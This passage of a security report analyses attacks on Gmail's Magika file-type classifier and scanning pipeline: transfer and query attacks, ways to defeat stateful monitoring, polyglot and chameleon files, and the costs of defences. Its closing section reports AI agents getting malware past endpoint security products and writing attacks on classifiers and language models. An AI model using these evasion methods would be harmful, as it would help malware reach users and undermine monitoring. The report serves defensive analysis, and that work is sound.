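The lenient rule also lets attackers evade detection by crashing the analysis. After section injection, 14% of the altered programs evaded SLIFER, and in about half of those cases the analysis had crashed. The OBELISK tests left out programs that caused errors, so their figures don't include this kind of evasion. For Gmail, the equivalent question is what happens to a file that makes the PDF scanner fail. If a specialised scanner crashes, a provider could reasonably send the file to another scanner.

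### Hardening, forwarding or running more scanners

To reduce the harm from misrouting, a provider can harden the gate, forward files with uncertain labels to extra scanners, or run several scanners on every file, but the costs of these options differ enormously.

The keyed step adds almost no computation. The other extreme is to run every scanner on every file. If a provider has ten scanners that each take one second per file, running them all on 100 billion files a week would keep 1.65 million processors busy, ten times as many as running one. Misrouting would disappear because the right scanner would always run. With the invented miss rates, evasion can't exceed 10%, and it may be lower if a second scanner sometimes catches what the PDF scanner misses. But if each scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files, ten of them could flag nearly 1%, or about a billion files a week.

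Between these extremes, a provider could run all ten scanners only on files that the gate can't identify. Google has said that Magika leaves 3% of files unidentified, so the provider would need about 45,000 extra processors, or 27% more than if it ran one scanner on each file.

Under that arrangement, only *confident* misrouting counts towards m. If an attack changes the label on 90% of malicious PDFs but leaves a third of those labels uncertain, m is 0.6 and evasion falls from 73% to 52%. The attacker can change more bytes until the classifier's confidence in the wrong label exceeds that label's threshold. Nobody has measured how many more bytes that takes for Magika.

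The provider could also run the scanner for the second most likely type. If an attacker stops as soon as another label overtakes PDF, PDF may still be in second place, and the PDF scanner would run. Again, an attacker who knew about the rule could keep changing the file until PDF fell lower. It could also help to compare Magika with the older type detectors that Gmail runs beside it, and to run the scanners for both types when the detectors disagree. This would also help with files that are valid in two formats. Nasr and colleagues say that the routing stage can send a file to more than one scanner, so neither rule would need a new kind of pipeline.

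Any scheme that forwards only some files depends on how well the gate ranks them. *WebOverlay* (2026) reports a failure outside security, where a lightweight classifier screened 2,364 web pages for pop-ups and similar overlays before passing them to a better one. The first classifier scored almost every page near 0.5. At a threshold that kept every true overlay, it forwarded 98.9% of pages. Halving the traffic to the second classifier lost about a third of the overlays, which the second classifier couldn't recover because it never received those pages.

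#### A two-stage filter at Anthropic

When the ranking is good, forwarding can take very little computing. The AI company Anthropic uses a two-stage filter to detect requests for help with chemical, biological and other weapons. The first stage, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reads numbers the language model has already computed while writing its answer, so it needs almost no extra computing. In a month of tests on live traffic, it forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the whole system refused 0.05% of queries, down from 0.38% under the previous system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to computing, compared with 23.7% for its predecessor.

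The first stage can flag more than a hundred times as many exchanges as the system finally refuses, because a mistaken flag only sends the exchange to the second stage. The system then averages the two stages' scores, whereas OBELISK discards the static model's estimate once it forwards a program. The two stages make less similar errors than a pair of separate classifiers would, so each can correct the other. Combining scores in OBELISK might have prevented some of the losses that Nebula caused.

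Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut biology blocks on a newer model by about 85% to reduce false alarms.

### The load an attacker can impose

Forwarding lets outsiders increase the pipeline's workload. Attacks on OBELISK raised its average time per program even when they failed. The altered programs were larger, which slowed feature extraction, and those that got past the first two stages without being cleared went to the emulator. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether attackers could use this to overload the behavioural stage.

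Such an attacker wouldn't need malware, only harmless programs that leave the static model uncertain. OBELISK takes about 8.4 seconds to process each of these decoys, about 32 times as long as the 0.26 seconds for a program that the model clears at once. Emulating a million decoys would take one processor 94 days. A company with thousands of processors would barely notice, but one with a hundred would need all of them for most of a day.

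Making a gate uncertain should also be easier than making it confidently wrong. An attacker who can't find bytes that make Magika label a PDF as a Windows program may still find some that lower every label's probability below its threshold. If the provider runs ten scanners on each such file, the attacker has multiplied the scanning work by ten without causing a misclassification.

The provider can limit how many files from one sender go to the extra scanners, or set a time limit for each file, but it then has to choose what happens to files beyond the limit. Holding them delays legitimate mail, and delivering them after a single scan brings back the misrouting the extra scanners were meant to prevent. A hardened gate avoids this choice because the keyed step takes the same amount of computing for every file, but it can't correct the routing of a file it has misrouted. Running every scanner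 on every file also takes a predictable amount of computing per file, and it may be practical for a small organisation that receives a few thousand attachments a day. At one second per scan, running ten scanners on 5,000 files would take less than 14 hours of one processor's time.

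## What a well-resourced attacker can still do

Nasr and colleagues describe the attacker who fooled Gmail's keyed classifier about 20% of the time as "highly resourced". That attacker could change 50 bytes and had enough computing power to train 512 substitute models, but did not have a stolen key or send Gmail test files. Other attackers might have a stolen key, send test files, or know enough about file formats to get malware past the scanners without attacking the classifier.

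### What each defence assumes

| Resource | Defences that assume the attacker lacks it | What it achieved in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | New seed, new architecture, secret offsets, similarity unpairing | Over 90% success against secret offsets |
| Similar training files | Almost none | Enough to train every substitute |
| Queries to the live system | All private models, including the keyed one | Less computing needed to defeat secret offsets |
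| Stolen parameters or keys | All private models, including the keyed one | 90% success with five bytes against the undefended Magika |
| Knowledge of file formats | Any defence that only raises the number of bytes to change | 90% success with 13 free bytes on seven formats |

Adversarial training and random deletion don't depend on secrets, so they can still help against an attacker who has the model's parameters.

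Extra computing power helps mainly by letting an attacker use more substitutes. The attacker can also test more candidate changes at each step of the search, but Nasr and colleagues found that going beyond about 8,192 (2¹³) candidates per step adds little.

Training files are probably the easiest resource to get. But if Google trained its private model on files that outsiders rarely see, an attacker's substitute models might resemble it less closely. Nasr and colleagues didn't measure how much protection that would give.

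### Stolen parameters and keys

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the system could still fool the deployed classifier. The key makes the network's mistakes hard to predict from outside, but it doesn't make them less common. Someone with the parameters and the key can scramble each altered file exactly as Gmail does and see how the real network responds. This direct attack succeeds more often than a transfer attack. If the scramble includes mixing, it might even require altering fewer bytes than the attack on the original Magika, because each altered byte changes four of the bytes the network reads.

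Stealing only the key would still help the attacker, who could train substitute models under the same key. The seed would then be the main difference between the substitutes and Gmail's model, and a large ensemble can overcome most of that difference.

Someone who stole only the parameters would have to work out the key. In AprilPyone and Kiya's tests on images, trial and error broke one of three keyed scrambles. Nasr and colleagues don't report a similar test on one round of AES, so it would be unwise to count on the key staying secret once the parameters leak.

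A provider that discovers a theft can choose a new key and train a new network, which makes the stolen one another substitute with the wrong key. An undiscovered theft is worse because the attacker can test files in private for as long as the old network stays in use.

### Learning from Gmail's responses

In a *query attack*, the attacker sends altered files to the live system and uses its responses to choose the next alterations. The attacker doesn't need the classifier's parameters or any substitute models. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the first attack on image classifiers that used only the final decision needed more than 100,000 queries, and later attacks cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

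Nasr and colleagues accept that a large enough search of this kind could defeat the keyed classifier. Their own search would be impractical to run through Gmail because testing 8,192 candidates at each of 13 steps would take 106,496 messages. The attacker would also need to know how much each change lowers the probability of the correct label, but can see at most whether Gmail accepts and delivers a file. Harmless files usually arrive whichever scanner examines them, so the attacker learns most from malicious files, which Gmail may flag.

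Debenedetti and colleagues express the cost of a query attack as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the system flags, c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_flagged is the extra cost of being caught. Suppose a query costs a tenth of a cent and each flagged one costs a further dollar, for a replacement account. One attack they tested on an image classifier made 3,591 queries, of which 1,789 were flagged, so it would cost about $1,793. Another made 328 queries with 244 flagged and would cost about $244. Almost all of the cost in both cases comes from being caught. In every existing attack they tested, the classifier flagged at least half of the queries.

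An attacker can get fewer queries flagged by making more unflagged ones, sometimes far more. One of the redesigned attacks cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. That trade is worthwhile only if a flagged query is about 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, designed attacks that balance the two kinds of query to minimise the total penalty.

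All these measurements come from images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly and find the exact point where the label changes. Bytes don't allow such fine adjustments, so the query counts may not apply to Magika.

### Rate limits, monitoring and new keys

A rate limit slows an attacker only if new accounts are hard to get. At a hypothetical limit of 500 test files per account per day, one account would take 213 days to send 106,496 queries. An attacker with 213 accounts would finish in a day.

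The provider can also try to detect query attacks, which usually send many slightly different versions of the same item. A *stateful defence* keeps a record of past queries and reacts when a new one is too similar. A defence called Blacklight compares queries from all accounts together, so an attacker can't hide by spreading queries across accounts. Its developers estimated that the fastest successful attack would take about three years if the attacker had to wait for the record to be cleared each day.

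In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) broke Blacklight and three similar defences. Their attacks raised the success rate against the best defence from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. Monitoring that reacts visibly can help an attacker, because each rejected query revealed something about which queries the defence treated as too similar, and the attacks used this to adapt.

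Monitoring also produces false alarms. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived limits on how many attacks such a defence can detect at a given false alarm rate. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that a series of stills from one security camera can look like an attack. Email would be difficult because companies send millions of invoices and tickets that differ by only a few characters.

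The best evidence that monitoring can protect malware detectors comes from *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023), which combines several warning signs, such as unusual sets of features, rather than relying only on similarity between queries. It cut the rate at which query attacks evaded Android and Windows malware detectors by more than 80%, and an attacker who knew exactly how it worked still couldn't achieve significant evasion. But the attacks changed lists of features and didn't have to produce working programs. Rashid and Such also tested their own defence, and Blacklight's results looked just as strong before other people attacked it.

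Changing the key regularly should also limit query attacks, because what the attacker has learned goes out of date. If Gmail replaced its key and network every week, an attacker allowed 500 queries per account per day would need 31 accounts to complete 106,496 queries within the week, and the altered file would also have to arrive before the next change. Nasr and colleagues didn't test key changes, so nobody knows how often a file that fooled the old network would fool the new one. For each change, the provider must train a new network and check its accuracy on every file type before using it.

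None of these measures does much against a transfer attack, because the attacker sends Gmail only the finished file.

### Unrelated models and random bytes

All 512 substitute models in the main test of the keyed classifier used Magika's design and training method. Nasr and colleagues accept that adversarial examples made on entirely unrelated models might still work, but didn't measure how often.

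An attacker may not need a model. Nasr and colleagues also changed bytes at random, averaging over five runs, and found that the keyed classifier can still fail when enough bytes change. This supports their suggestion that some of the 20% success rate with 50 changed bytes came from ordinary error rather than transfer.

An attacker could put random values in all 464 free bytes at the start of a PDF. If the other 48 bytes are together at the beginning, 29 of the 96 scrambled blocks change completely and 67 stay the same, including the one with the PDF header. The network may still recognise the file from the unchanged blocks. If it doesn't, the attacker can't control which wrong label it returns, and its confidence in every label may be below the threshold. Random changes are therefore much more useful against a provider that treats unidentified files as harmless than against one that sends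 them to several scanners.

### Tricks that need no neural network

Attackers were getting files past type detection long before anyone used neural networks for it. Jana and Shmatikov's 2012 paper, *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, described 45 ways to get simple, well-known viruses past antivirus scanners without changing the malicious code. All 36 scanners they tested were vulnerable to some of the attacks.

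The attacks fell into two classes. A *chameleon* attack makes a file look like one type to the scanner and another to the program that opens it. Scanners identified types from short markers, often at fixed positions, so a file with a misleading marker could get the wrong analysis. An infected TAR archive that looked like a ZIP archive evaded 16 scanners. A *werewolf* attack makes the scanner misread the structure of a file whose type it has identified correctly. In one case, an archive's header gave a false length for one of its files. A standard program detected the error and recovered the infected file, but 35 of the 36 scanners missed it.

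Jana and Shmatikov also tested Gmail without knowing which scanner it used, and three of their attacks got through. The specific flaws are old, but the chameleon attacks had the same aim as the attack on Magika and did not require gradients.

A learned classifier may resist some chameleon attacks better because it uses evidence from its whole input instead of stopping at the first matching marker. It doesn't prevent werewolf attacks, which work even if the file goes to the right scanner. For example, the PDF scanner may miss malicious code in an oddly structured PDF.

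Jana and Shmatikov explain why it is hard to make each scanner read files exactly as the recipient's software does, which is the obvious remedy. Many formats have incomplete specifications, and programs accept files that break the rules, each in its own way. They cite research in which up to 68% of Windows programs in circulation had structural anomalies, so a provider can't just reject irregular files. Developers struggle even when they are trying to match another program's behaviour. Of 743 compatibility bugs between OpenOffice and Microsoft Office, 238 came from processing files. Rewriting every file into a standard form doesn't avoid the problem, since the software that does the rewriting must first read the file correctly.

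### Files that are valid in two formats

A *polyglot* is a file that is valid in two or more formats, such as one that opens as a picture in an image viewer but runs as a script in another program. Hardening a gating classifier that must return one label won't make it send a polyglot to both of the right scanners. If it labels that file "image", the label is correct, but the script scanner doesn't run. One of Jana and Shmatikov's test files was both a harmless TAR archive and an infected ZIP archive, and 20 of the 36 scanners missed the infection.

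Criminals and spies use polyglots. *Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) surveyed threat reports and found 30 such files and 15 attacks that used them, including attacks by the North Korean group Lazarus. Most of the attackers disguised their files as images. The paper also cites an earlier test in which four commercial security products missed all 199 malicious files that were both JPEG images and Java programs.

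A polyglot can keep a normal extension, which avoids one drawback of the attack on Magika. But opening the file normally may run only the harmless part. In the Lazarus attack, a malicious Word document had to open the hidden part with the right program.

Koch and colleagues trained a neural network, PolyConv, to detect polyglots and compared it with existing tools:

| Task | PolyConv, F1 | Best existing tool, F1 |
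|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a file is a polyglot | 99.20% | 93.32% |
| Name every format in the file | 99.47% | 83.74% |

The score for detecting polyglots is less impressive than it looks because the test set had 213,109 polyglots and only 9,975 ordinary files. A program that called every file a polyglot would get an F1 of 97.7%. In real mail nearly every file is ordinary, so PolyConv's false alarm rate matters most. At an illustrative rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag a billion of every 100 billion ordinary files.

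Naming every format is more useful for a gate, because the provider can then send the file to a scanner for each one. PolyConv was trained on 13 common formats, and Koch and colleagues can't guarantee good results on others. They name Microsoft Office's XML-based formats as a gap. They also warn that the second format in a large enough file can sit beyond the part the network reads. This problem is much more serious for Magika, because it reads so little of each file.

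For images, the provider can remove hidden content without having to detect it. Koch and colleagues built a tool called ImSan that opens each image and saves only the picture to a new file. It removed the hidden format from all 392 polyglots in their test. Rules that searched images for extra content found only 82% of polyglots. This approach is harder to apply to PDFs or Office documents, where the recipient may need features such as forms and macros. Some users would also lose information stored with their photographs.

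### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Critics of research on adversarial examples argue that work on gradients defends against attacks that hardly anyone carries out. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders don't have such a system's parameters and can't easily query it, so the most practical attacks make simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.

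The record of known attacks fits this view. The November 2026 version of MITRE's *Masquerading* (2023), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists 21 groups, campaigns and malicious programs that disguised file types. For example, the hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2016 gave programs the extension .txt. Others used false icons or image headers, and one used a polyglot. None of the 21 descriptions mentions an attack on a machine-learning model.

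That doesn't prove such attacks never happen. Investigators can easily spot a program named as a text file, but 13 unusual bytes in a PDF comment don't look suspicious. A provider that delivered the PDF might never learn that the gate had mislabelled it.

Nasr and colleagues point out that Magika was an exception. The critics' main reasons didn't apply to it, because anyone could download the parameters that Gmail was using and test files without sending any queries. A public gating model can therefore make the mathematical attack easier than hiding malicious code from a specialised scanner.

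An attacker with a copy of the model may not need gradients. Nasr and colleagues also consider one who tries random changes on the copy and keeps whichever works best, which takes more computing but much less mathematics. Access to the model matters more than the method, so the absence of known gradient attacks offers little reassurance to organisations that route files with the public Magika model.

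The critics' case is stronger for Gmail now than it was before the defence, because outsiders no longer have the model. Attackers can also get past the scanners without fooling the classifier. The banking malware IcedID, one of the cases in Koch and colleagues' survey, arrived in a password-protected ZIP file. A mail scanner can't read the contents of such a file without the password, even if the provider routes it correctly, so an attacker who can persuade a victim to enter the password has little reason to train 512 neural networks to fool the classifier.

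### AI agents and the need for expertise

One reason for attackers to prefer simple methods is that few people can both write malware and fool neural networks. AI agents, which use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, could change that. *BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against six security products that watch for malicious activity on Windows computers. Using small, cheap models, the agents got a working malicious program past the product in 71 of 90 runs. Without an agent's help, standard versions of the same programs got through in only 3 of 18 tests.

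The agents still benefited from human expertise. Yuan and colleagues gave them a collection of publicly known techniques. Without it, one model's successes fell from 17 out of 18 to 13, and another's from 15 to 9. At least the stronger model, then, kept most of its ability.

Detailed feedback also helped the models. Each succeeded in 14 of 18 runs on its first attempt. Further attempts with only a pass or fail result didn't raise that number, while reports of which checks had failed raised it to 17 for one model and 15 for the other. These differences are small, but they suggest that a provider should reveal as little as possible about why it rejected a file. Gmail's responses are closer to pass or fail than to a detailed report.

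*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the attack on Magika than that study, whose products aren't file-type classifiers. Its agents received research papers describing defences against adversarial examples, along with the code, and had to write attacks. The best agent broke 21% of 51 real implementations of defences for image classifiers. Another broke 75% of simplified versions written for teaching but only 13% of the real ones, mostly because research code is messy.

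That was in March 2025. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) described agents that invented white-box attacks on language models, outperforming more than 30 existing methods. The agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attack on Magika from a language-model attack, so improvements in such attacks may carry over to file classifiers.

An agent could help with work that has so far required specialists, such as training substitutes and finding the free bytes in each format. Much of the necessary knowledge is already public, as is a tool that locates free bytes in 40 formats. Nasr and colleagues withheld their attack code to keep it out of real malware campaigns, but withholding it will delay attackers less if an agent can rebuild the code from the published description. An agent can't supply a stolen key, however, and it still needs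 accounts to query Gmail.
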